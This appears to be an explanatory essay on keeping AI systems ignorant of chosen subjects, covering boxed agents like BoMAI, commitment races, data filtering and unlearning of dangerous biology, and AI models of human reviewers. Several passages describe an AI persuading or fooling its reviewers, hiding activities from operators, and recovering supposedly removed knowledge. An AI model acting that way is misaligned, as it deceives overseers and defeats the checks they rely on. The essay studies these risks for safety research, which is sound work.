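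A value of zero therefore applies only to particular observations and a particular task, and a general-purpose AI keeps getting new tasks. It also makes the AI indifferent to the subject rather than averse to it, so any small reward for looking would be enough to make it look. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the designer to know what influences what, that the diagrams work poorly when those influences change, and that they don't show how strong an incentive is.

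### An agent with no use for the outside world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to design a situation in which even a very capable agent would have no use for power. Their Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes and chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current one. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the operator can leave, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

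BoMAI might persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but the episode's rewards are already fixed by the time the operator leaves the room, so nothing that happens outside can raise them. In a causal influence diagram, no chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through the outside world to the rewards it tries to maximize.

This isn't yet a proof, because BoMAI has to learn how its world works and could learn the wrong thing. Its experience might fit two world models equally well, one in which its reward is whatever the operator gives and another in which its reward is the number that ends up in a certain computer memory cell. Somebody could tamper with that cell after the door opens, so an agent that believed the second model would have a motive to trick the operator into arranging the tampering. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*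 (2021) explains that interventions outside must be useless to the agent and that the agent must also believe they are.

The remedy is to favour models that need little memory during an episode. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a model's initial probability by a number β below 1. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs only enough memory to represent the room. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model is among the candidates BoMAI considers, and that any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model does. They proved that if these assumptions hold, the room is opaque, and nobody has tampered with the computer, then BoMAI will probably plan only with harmless models from some episode onwards. Designers can bring that probability as close to 1 as they like by making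 β small enough.

The second assumption makes the algorithm impractical, since BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The theorem also doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it settles on harmless models. For that period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that, long before the agent knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

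The proof is about affecting the outside world, and BoMAI still has plenty of reason to learn about that world. The operator asks questions about it and judges the answers by what they know. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to form an accurate model of cancer if the operator supplies enough relevant data. They note that an advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists even if it never observed one. They also accept that BoMAI gains by giving answers that convince the operator, whether or not the answers are correct. That would make the operator's mind one of the most useful things for it to understand. The design even includes curiosity. The more BoMAI expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to a human mentor for a whole episode. This exploration fades only because less remains to be learned.

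An agent has an incentive to influence something only if its decision can affect its utility through that thing. It has an incentive to know about something whenever that knowledge would tell it more about its utility than it already observes. Locking the operator's room removes BoMAI's incentive to influence the outside world, but not its incentive to know about it, because that world has already shaped the operator inside. A designer who wanted BoMAI to have no use for human psychology would have to remove the human from the scoring. Cohen and colleagues say that an automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks, but that nobody knows how to score some others automatically, such as constructing good arguments.

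### When it pays not to know

Information can have negative value only if at least one condition of Good's theorem fails. The simplest case is when knowing spoils something. In an example that Schwarz adapts, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense. They would rather not learn who the villain is before choosing, because the novel would then be dull and they would pick the biography. The football fan with a recorded match is in the same position. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that reading a novel whose ending you know is a different act, which would save the theorem, but the reader has a good reason not to look either way.

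A reason like this could apply to a whole subject, and it would still hold if the agent got better at reasoning. But the agent would have this reason only if its designer had given it a preference for not knowing, and high enough stakes could outweigh that preference.

An agent may also want to keep facts from its later self. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti analysed this in 2000 for people who give extra weight to the present. A smoker, for example, might count anything in the future at half the weight of the same thing now. Smoking tomorrow would bring a pleasure of 3 and, later on, a harm of either 4 or 10, with equal probability. Today the pleasure and the harm are both in the future and are discounted equally, so the harm outweighs the pleasure even if it is only 4. Tomorrow the pleasure will be in the present, and only the harm will be halved. If the smoker knows nothing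 more by then, the average harm of 7 will count as 3.5, and they will abstain. If they have learned that the harm is 4, it will count as 2, and they will smoke. Because today's smoker prefers to abstain tomorrow, they do better not to find out how large the harm is.

Not looking up the figure protects only resolutions that the facts would weaken. It also works around a defect that an agent able to change itself would do better to remove. Such an agent could make tomorrow's self weigh things as today's self does, and then look up the figure safely.

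Other exceptions come from theories that replace expected utility. Pettigrew explains that Good's theorem fails for the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, which allows an agent to care especially about avoiding bad outcomes. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. Say that r(p) = p², and that a lottery has 100 tickets. A safe option pays 1 on every ticket. A gamble pays 1 on the first 89 tickets, nothing on ticket 90 and 2 on the last ten. The gamble scores

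0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901,

so the agent takes the safe option. Before choosing, it could find out whether its ticket is among the first 89. If it is, both options pay 1. If it isn't, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, and the agent switches to it. Asking therefore amounts to taking the gamble, which the agent currently ranks below the safe option, so it would pay a small amount not to find out.

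An obvious reply is that an agent which pays to avoid free facts has irrational preferences, though Maurice Allais, the economist who devised the choice behind this example, thought such preferences perfectly rational. Even if he was right, they are a poor basis for closing off a subject. The agent's reluctance depends on the odds and the prizes, regardless of what the lottery is about. The agent would also have no objection to learning about its ticket if it could first bind itself to the safe option.

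Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined a related problem in 2008, for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities. Pettigrew's discussion of Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how it arises. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One bet wins if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow or black, and another wins if it is yellow or red. A cautious agent compares the lowest possible chance of winning each bet, which is two thirds for yellow-or-black and one third for yellow-or-red, so it prefers yellow-or-black. Suppose it first finds out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet needs a black ball, whose chance could be zero, and the second needs a red one, whose chance is at least one third, so the agent switches to yellow-or-red. By finding out first, it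 exchanges a known two-thirds chance of winning for one that could be as low as one third.

Some would reply that a rational agent should have definite probabilities. Either way, the problem here arises because the agent knows too little about the urn. If it learned how many of the balls were black, it would have definite probabilities, and Good's theorem would apply again. Vague beliefs therefore give an agent a reason to avoid certain partial answers, and a strong reason to investigate the subject thoroughly.

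The most practical reasons not to know something come from other agents. Suppose knowing the combination to the safe would save a shop assistant trouble worth 5, but robbers threaten only assistants who know it, and the expected loss from these threats is 20. The assistant is better off not learning it.

This can happen without a threat. Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white box, in which the chooser can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the chooser to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The chooser thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Someone who doesn't look takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. Someone who looks becomes confident that the predictor expected it and takes the black box, which was worth only 50 cents on average by the original estimate.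 On the view that a choice can't change what is already in the boxes, it is better not to look.

The usual reply is that the harm comes from how others respond to the agent's knowledge. An assistant who could learn the combination in secret would still gain by it. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* went further, arguing that information should never harm a rational agent unless someone is punishing it for having learned it. The commenter's remedy is to be *updateless*, which means responding to each new fact as one's past self would have wanted. An assistant who had firmly resolved never to open the safe under threat could learn the combination without danger, provided the robbers believed this. But an agent that always followed its early policies would lose much of the benefit of learning. To avoid that loss, it would have to decide which facts to act on, and that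 decision would itself depend on the facts.

An AI could have a strategic reason to stay ignorant of a whole subject if that subject consisted of possible blackmailers, such as distant superintelligences, which can coerce only an AI that thinks about them. The reason would last only while the AI was vulnerable to threats, and a more capable AI might find a way to stop giving in to them.

### Committing before looking

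In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes a situation in which an agent has a reason to know as little as possible about a rival. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will give in to a credible threat itself.

His illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it happen. Say that winning is worth 1, swerving costs 1 and a crash costs 10. A driver who looks first and sees that the other has no wheel can only swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit before finding out what the other has done. If looking first always means being the one who swerves, it is worth −1. Let q be the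 chance that the other driver has also committed without looking. Committing blind is then worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 = 1 − 11q,

which is better than −1 as long as q is below 2/11, or about 18%.

Kokotajlo stresses that moving first in this sense depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, and has little to do with which agent acts earlier. An agent that simulates a rival and learns the rival's commitments becomes the second mover, even if the rival has yet to act. An agent therefore has a reason to avoid some computations as well as some observations.

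The danger is that both sides commit in ignorance. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but their ideas of a fair demand differ slightly. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. One objection is that clever agents would foresee this and make better commitments. He answers that they are under pressure to commit as soon as possible, before they have become wise. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that an AI can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by altering its own code. He held these claims tentatively and was not certain that the problem is a big one.

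*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an agent should not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. The agent would be limiting its inquiry out of self-interest. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a weaker claim instead, that the method might keep a small conflict between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

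Even if the proposal worked, the limit would be temporary. An agent in a commitment race has a reason not to learn about its rival until it has committed. After that, it wants to know a great deal about the rival, including whether the rival has noticed the commitment. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who throws away the steering wheel is likely to crash if the other driver doesn't see it happen.

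## Can one subject be closed off when facts are connected?

Even an AI with a good reason to leave a subject alone might learn about it indirectly, because facts about other things carry information about it. Yudkowsky raised two such difficulties, one about the basement and one about the number 333.

### A basement under another name

Suppose an AI is rewarded for predicting everything in a house except the basement, and its designers delete any variable labelled "basement". A pump in the basement runs half the time. While it runs, the lights dim, the pipes hum and the water meter turns. An AI that forecasts these three signals separately gives each a probability of 1/2, so it gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8. But the signals always occur together, so the best forecast gives a probability of 1/2 to all three occurring and 1/2 to none occurring.

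To make that forecast, and to predict the meter reading after hearing the hum, the AI needs an internal quantity that is 1 when the signals are present and 0 when they aren't. This quantity is 1 exactly when the pump is running, though nobody has labelled it "pump". If the pump also starts more often after rain and slows down as it wears out, the AI must also track the water level and the wear to forecast accurately. A designer who searched the system for anything labelled "basement" would find none of these quantities.

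Yudkowsky expected many naive solutions to end this way, because a stand-in model of the basement makes the AI's other predictions more accurate.

The designers' one remedy is to withhold the evidence. An AI that receives no signals from this house can't know whether the pump is running, however clever it is, but it can't predict anything else about the house either.

### The number 333

Withholding evidence doesn't work in mathematics, because an agent can reach a conclusion by thought alone. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could build a really good mathematician that never knew or cared whether 333 was prime. It isn't prime, since it equals 3 × 111.

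The designer could begin by deleting those two products from the mathematician's memory. But it can work out the first one again:

3 × (100 + 10 + 1) = 300 + 30 + 3 = 333.

Blocking this calculation would require giving up either the rule for multiplying out a bracket or the sum 300 + 30 + 3. The mathematician needs that sum, because it is what the numeral "333" means.

Next come digit sums. In the old checking method called casting out nines, a number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits. This works because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of 9:

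333 = 3 × (99 + 1) + 3 × (9 + 1) + 3 = (3 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3).

The first bracket is a multiple of 9, and the second adds up to 9, so 9 divides 333. The designer could make an exception to the rule for this one number. But the proof of the rule covers every number, so the mathematician would have to forget the proof too, or accept it and reject one of its consequences.

Ordinary addition also reveals the answer. If two numbers share a factor, their sum has that factor too. There are 166 ways to write 333 as a sum of two positive whole numbers, and in 58 of them the two numbers share a factor greater than 1, as in 330 + 3, 300 + 33 and 296 + 37. The mathematician would have to avoid noticing the shared factor in more than a third of these sums. Subtraction gives infinitely many more cases, such as 336 − 3 and 339 − 6.

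A detector might watch for the number 333 and stop the mathematician in time. But 333 can also appear as 18² + 9, half of 666, or 101001101 in binary. To catch these, the detector has to calculate what each expression equals. If it works out 9 × 37 to check whether the result is 333, it has found a factorisation of 333.

The designer can't remove the arithmetic that shows 333 is not prime without removing most of arithmetic. The alternative is to block only the last step, from "333 = 3 × 111" to "333 is not prime". A pocket calculator never takes that step, because it multiplies without any concept of a prime. A mathematician that has the concept could leave 333 unclassified, but this would make other facts uncertain too. There are 78 primes below 400. If the mathematician classified every number except 333, it could say only that there were 78 or 79, and anything it derived from the count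 would be equally uncertain. It would also have to avoid looking up the total, because it could then work out by subtraction that 333 is not prime.

Teaching the system that 333 is prime would be worse, because that belief contradicts 3 × 111 = 333, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

### What a competent agent has to model

The pump and the number 333 are single cases, and a better design might avoid the problems they illustrate. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind give a more general reason to expect trouble. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and on facts about the world, whose influences on one another can be represented in a causal influence diagram.

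They assumed that the decision doesn't affect those facts, that the best decision depends on how probable the facts are, and that the agent copes with a very wide range of changes to its surroundings. For example, somebody might force any fact to take a certain value, or pick at random between several such changes. The agent is told which change has happened but gets no further training before it has to choose.

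Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent always chooses optimally, an observer who knows the payoffs and sees what the agent does after each change can reconstruct the causal diagram and all its probabilities for every fact that influences the payoff. The result holds for all but a vanishingly small set of finely tuned cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small.

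The observer's method is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an AI decides whether to switch on a pump. Pumping gains 3 if the basement floods and loses 1 if it stays dry. Let p be the chance of a flood after heavy rain, which the observer wants to learn. The observer tells the AI that there will be heavy rain with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will make sure the basement stays dry. Pumping is then worth

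q × [3p − (1 − p)] − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.

The AI should pump once q is above 1/(4p). If it switches to pumping at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.5. We can therefore infer the AI's probability of flooding from its choices, even though it has never reported one.

The theorem exempts any fact that has no influence on the payoff, but it doesn't exempt a fact just because the agent never observes it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To judge these patients' risks well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

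They also proved a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to find good decisions for any other payoff that depends on the same facts. So a stand-in model that the AI built for an innocent purpose, such as running the pump, could also help with whatever the designer was afraid of.

Most agents act more than once and change the world as they go. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for them. Their world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent receives goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then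 determine an estimate P̂ of each P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent is only half as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) and an event has P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.01. Even a mediocre agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can carry out long enough plans.

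The proof again relies on a bet. The observer asks the agent to try the same action in the same state many times. With its first move, the agent must bet on either at most r successes or more than r. A competent agent picks the likelier one. As r rises, the agent's choice switches near the typical number of successes, and the observer can infer P from that number.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The reconstructed model was still accurate on average, provided the agent did well on average at long goals.

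One exception is an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, because it needs no model that anyone could recover from its choices. Rare events are another. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the half-successful agent with 101 sub-goals has an error bound of about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so it might behave as if the event never happened.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their world. Randomness makes the reconstruction less accurate but doesn't prevent it.

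### Good at everything except one subject

A designer who wants to close off a subject would excuse the agent from goals about it. This helps because the proof estimates each event's probability by setting goals about that event, so if no goal concerns the basement, this part of the proof no longer applies to it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes the general point that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

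An AI's success at other goals can still depend indirectly on what it knows about the closed-off subject. Suppose the fuse box is in the basement, and an AI has to provide light in a dark room upstairs. If the lamp went out when somebody switched on a kettle, a fuse has probably blown and the AI should fetch a torch. If the owner turned the lamp off, the AI should press the switch. The room looks the same either way, so an AI that ignores why the lamp went out will sometimes do the wrong thing.

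Nayebi proved a lower bound on what such confusion costs. Let s be the share of test cases in which the agent treats two such histories alike although they call for opposite choices. Let γ be how far the better choice's chance of success lies above one half. The agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance is then at least

s × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

If the agent confuses the histories in 1% of cases, and the better choice works 80% of the time, then γ is 0.3 and the shortfall is at least 0.375%. An agent could therefore have a blind spot and still perform very well on average. But if its designers train it to reduce the shortfall below that level, it has to start telling the histories apart. It will then have some internal record of whether the switch will work, which amounts to a model of the fuse.

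That record can leave out a lot. The AI needs to know whether the fuse has blown, but not what colour the box is or who was last downstairs. According to the theorems, an agent that must do well everywhere else needs a stand-in model of only those basement features that make a difference elsewhere, and only in as much detail as that difference requires. Most of a basement's contents affect nothing upstairs, so the agent doesn't have to model them. A model of a human mind could leave out less, since almost anything a person thinks could affect what they do.

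These are minimum requirements, and a trained system may learn more than it needs. They also concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent plans with this information or knows it in any deeper sense.

An agent can even perform better when its world model leaves things out. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, had a simulated robot arm plan how to move blocks on a table. A robot whose hand is far from a block gains nothing by predicting what would happen if it closed its gripper. When a language model first narrowed the options to actions that could work, the robot had fewer plans to search through and earned higher rewards than it did with a full world model. But in a test with a limited search budget, wrong judgements about which actions were possible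 led to catastrophic failures, even with a perfect simulator.

### Inferring what is missing

The theorems describe what competent agents must contain, but not how readily real language models fill in gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) was an early test of whether a model could recover a fact that developers had censored from its training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a model further on distances between known cities and a city they never named. Three distances are enough to fix a point on a map, but no single training document contained all of them. The model could still say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without any examples in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

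Some of the study's other models were trained only on single coin flips and could identify whether the coin was biased. Others were trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function and could define it. Each task supplied many hints about one hidden fact. Real training data would usually contain fewer and messier hints, so the experiments show that models can make such inferences, but not how often they will.

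*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) measured how much text must be removed from the training data before a model stops getting a fact right. To train models on certain facts in English but not in Persian, the researchers first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital. The models still got many of these facts right in Persian. Some of these correct answers could have carried over from English, but on one measure, 30.1% of them were for facts that the model got wrong in English.

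Removing every sentence about the subject of the fact worked much better, and it took out 8.5% of the Persian text. A control model that lost nearly as much text at random retained the facts, so the effect came from the missing evidence rather than the smaller amount of text. To keep a model from learning a country's capital, a developer therefore has to remove more or less everything about the country.

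### Removing dangerous biology

Filtering on that scale can work, and the strongest evidence is *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers wanted language models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. About 92% of documents were not flagged. In the stricter version, the researchers deleted all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

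The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them with questions about dual-use biology. The standard test was a poor measure of ignorance, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

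The filtered models kept their other abilities and stayed ignorant of the subject through a good deal of further training, but they could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. The researchers instructed the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, making them hard for non-experts to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered ones did. A later training step that disrupts how the network processes text on the subject made the models worse at answering from the abstract, though no combination of defences withstood every attack.

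The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology instead of leaving a gap, by having Claude rewrite the documents with errors and training on the result. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the forbidden questions. The researchers suspected that even wrong text about biology had familiarised the models with its concepts, which helped them guess.

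The researchers think filtering succeeded here, even though facts are connected, because this kind of scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Filters have done much worse with toxic language, which a model can produce without any specific knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering would probably fail for human psychology, since nearly everything people write contains some evidence about how people think.

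The AI developer Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025. It trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, but only one model in each pair saw harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien was glad that the results agreed with those of *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtering work he had led. He found them harder to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. A reader was less encouraged, and concluded that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, because one that knew plenty of chemistry and biology ought to be able to work out the rest.

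This is a serious objection. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far weaker than the best systems even of their own time, and the tests asked for facts rather than giving the models a long time to derive them. Some of the missing facts are harder to derive than others, though. Even an excellent biologist might not be able to reason out the result of a particular experiment on a virus, and might have to run it to find out.

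### Filtering and unlearning in 2026

Later work has made filtering more precise but also exposed more leaks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which gave a better trade-off between losing the unwanted ability and keeping the others. The method became more effective as models grew, up to the largest tested, which had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers still called filtering a blunt instrument, because it targets text related to a subject rather than the text that confers a dangerous ability. They warned that much larger models might learn that ability from the few passages a filter misses.

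*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested models that predict the effects of changes to proteins, and found that removing viral proteins from the training data mainly hurt predictions about viral proteins. A score of 1 means that a model ranks the effects exactly as laboratory tests do, and 0 means that its ranking is no better than chance. The removal lowered the score on viral tests by 0.116. After 3,000 steps of further training on data that included viral proteins, the gap had shrunk by about half, to 0.063. On other proteins, the remaining gap was only 0.010, small enough to be chance.

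*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method that steers knowledge into removable parameters. The test used a small model trained on Wikipedia text, only 3.7% of which was about biology, the subject to be removed. The researchers tested neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry separately from history and culture, because removing biology would be expected to harm knowledge of medicine most. The method initially withstood further training aimed at restoring the biology better than strict filtering did, but this advantage lasted only about 150 steps.

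*DETER* (2026) reports that even after sophisticated filtering, a model can keep learning about a forbidden subject from the remaining text. The researchers removed medical documents from a model's training data, then used some of them during training to push the model away from medical knowledge whenever it began to form. At every model size they tried, the suppression was more than twice as durable as with filtering alone. This approach is closer to an epistemic exclusion than filtering is, because it counteracts learning as well as withholding facts. But the training process applies the pressure, so it stops when training ends.

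Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training, so that developers would not have to train a new model each time they want to exclude something. Connections between facts cause the same trouble here as with 333. If a model forgets who Carl's grandmother is but remembers that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, it can work out the answer again. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore looks for the facts from which a model could rebuild the forgotten one, and removes enough of them to break each path. The paper tested this on the relations between characters in novels, where there are far fewer such paths than in a whole science.

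Most methods don't yet go that far. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six of them on three language models. Knowledge that a model no longer gave when asked directly could still be recovered, often easily, through other chains of reasoning. Questions that took several steps of inference sometimes recovered it more easily than simple ones. As of 2026, then, a developer who wants a model not to know something does better to keep it out from the start than to remove it later.

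### How much exclusion is enough?

Yudkowsky conceded that a practical exclusion might not require both perfect accuracy about everything else and no accuracy about the forbidden subject. How much knowledge of that subject is tolerable depends on how much harm each additional piece can do.

Filtering out dangerous biology can tolerate some errors because making a weapon takes many steps, and a model that knows some of them but lacks the hardest ones may be of little use to an attacker. A sensible test is whether the model helps more than the sources the attacker already has. *Deep Ignorance* similarly points out that when a model can search the web, a person could use the same search engine without it. Filtering therefore matters most for facts that are hard to find or understand, and it can still be useful if it misses many of the others.

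A designer could probably let an AI have general knowledge about distant superintelligences, such as that other civilisations might exist. The danger that Arbital describes begins when the AI works out in some detail what a particular one would want from it. An exclusion that kept the AI well short of such detail would be good enough, even if the AI could still discuss the subject in broad terms.

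Whether human minds can be closed off as a subject depends on which harm the designer wants to prevent. If the designer fears that a simulated person might suffer, crude statistical predictions about customers or drivers should be safe, though nobody knows how detailed a model can be before it matters morally. Manipulation is harder to prevent, because an AI might need only a few well-chosen facts about one operator.

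A system's knowledge of itself may be the hardest subject to close off. A system that knows how people train language models, and that someone will read its answers, could conclude in one step that it is such a model. Everything else it knows about language models would then be relevant to its own situation. Removing 99% of the text about AI from its training data might not make that step any harder.

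## Could a useful AI do without models of other minds?

An AI that designs a footbridge needs to know something about pedestrians. It could treat them as weights that arrive at a certain rate and walk at a certain speed, without modeling what any of them is thinking. Arbital calls an AI with this limitation a *behaviorist genie*. A *genie* is a task-directed AI, and the behaviorists were psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what people do and avoided talk of their inner lives. The genie is allowed to understand matter and technology as well as it can, but for minds it may use only simple models from an approved class.

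The restriction should keep the AI from manipulating its programmers and from mistreating people it simulates, which Arbital calls *mindcrime*. It should also make it harder for the AI to use knowledge of AI minds to improve itself repeatedly, or to model hostile superintelligences. An AI without a good understanding of minds could still do important work with materials and machines. Arbital therefore counts this among the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless, though the AI's builders would still have to solve most other safety problems.

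One way to build a genie is to have it detect when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about a mind, and hand that problem to an approved model. It has to catch indirect cases too, since people affect prices, traffic and most other things an AI might study. To rule out mindcrime, the designer also needs a *nonperson predicate*, a test that a computation passes only if it is certainly not a person. A test that rejected every computation would be safe, but it is hard to design one that passes enough of them for the AI to do its work without also passing some that are people. The genie also has to understand some of what its programmers intend but not enough to manipulate them, and it isn't obvious that such a level of understanding exists.

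Arbital's other design is an AI that doesn't improve itself and runs only algorithms that its developers know, with little ability to model people. The developers still have to stop it from building such models elsewhere, for example in a program it writes. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI studies it and always reject the psychology of its programmers. In Arbital's example, an AI tries every second to open a new subject that involves modelling people, which would be 86,400 requests a day. If each check took ten minutes, a day's requests would occupy 1,800 people for eight hours. Today's neural networks don't fit this design, because their developers don't know which algorithms training has produced.

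Paul Christiano commented beneath Arbital's entry that the idea wasn't worth thinking about until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such an AI would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble one way or another.

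His second reason is a good argument against developers who know about the fault and plan to work around it. But the case for doing without human models is stronger when developers don't know whether their system has a fault and need a way to find out.

### Good designs and good-looking designs

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made that case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine a team that wants an AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. The team tests the AI on invented city data, some of it outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The team must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

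Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI had no model of the people who check them. Say that half the designs an AI might submit are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

An AI that can predict its reviewers might present its bad designs so well that 80% of them pass. The share of approved designs that are good falls to

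0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%.

The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is now hardly more informative than a coin toss. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits. They compare it to a student preparing from past tests instead of the material, so that a high score reflects test-taking skill more than knowledge of the subject.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When reviewers reject a design, the developers adjust the system and try again, so the process favours systems that get past the reviewers. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Kumar and Garrabrant still consider this pressure much weaker than the pressure from an AI that models its reviewers. Developers apply it once per version, while such an AI can apply it to every design it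 considers.

They also argue that bugs do less damage in an AI that knows little about people. A bug might make the AI pursue some objective without limit. If the objective is solving puzzles, people are just in its way, though that could still end in their extinction, as the Alignment Newsletter points out in its summary of the essay. If the objective refers to what people want, an error as small as a reversed sign could make the AI pursue what they want least. A good psychological model of its operators would also make it easier for the AI to hide its activities from them or break into systems they believe are secure. Even an AI that correctly cares about human values can be exploited, because anyone who wants something from it can threaten the people it cares about.

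Predicting people may also create new agents. To predict what a determined person will do, an AI may have to search for plans that would achieve the person's goals, and a part of the AI that is good at this search could acquire goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think the extra risk is small. Their best argument is the one about audits, because it applies even to an AI with no ill intent. An AI that is rewarded when reviewers approve its designs will learn to please the reviewers if it can.

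### What the AI would have to be told

*Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that the transit example also illustrates the difficulties. A transit system is for people, so it is hard even to state the task without describing them. Even a more abstract task, such as a puzzle, reveals something about whoever set it. An AI might also perform best by copying certain human mental abilities, and it could pick up information about human preferences in the process.

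Kumar and Garrabrant ask how people would use an AI that doesn't model humans to bring about a good future, even if it could prove theorems perfectly or manufacture with atomic precision. Somebody would have to turn vague human wishes into exact tasks, and exact tasks usually omit things that people care about. They conclude only that developers should decide early in a project whether to model humans, because human modelling should be done very well or not at all.

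Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, accepted their reasoning but rejected their main conclusion. In a reply he summed up in the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that people want very specific behaviour from an AI, so it has to get a lot of information from them, and an AI that understands all that information has a model of people, if only an implicit one. For example, if a city has 300 streets and each may or may not get a tram line, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible networks. Each yes-or-no fact about what the residents want halves the number of networks left at best, so narrowing them down to one takes at least 300 such facts.

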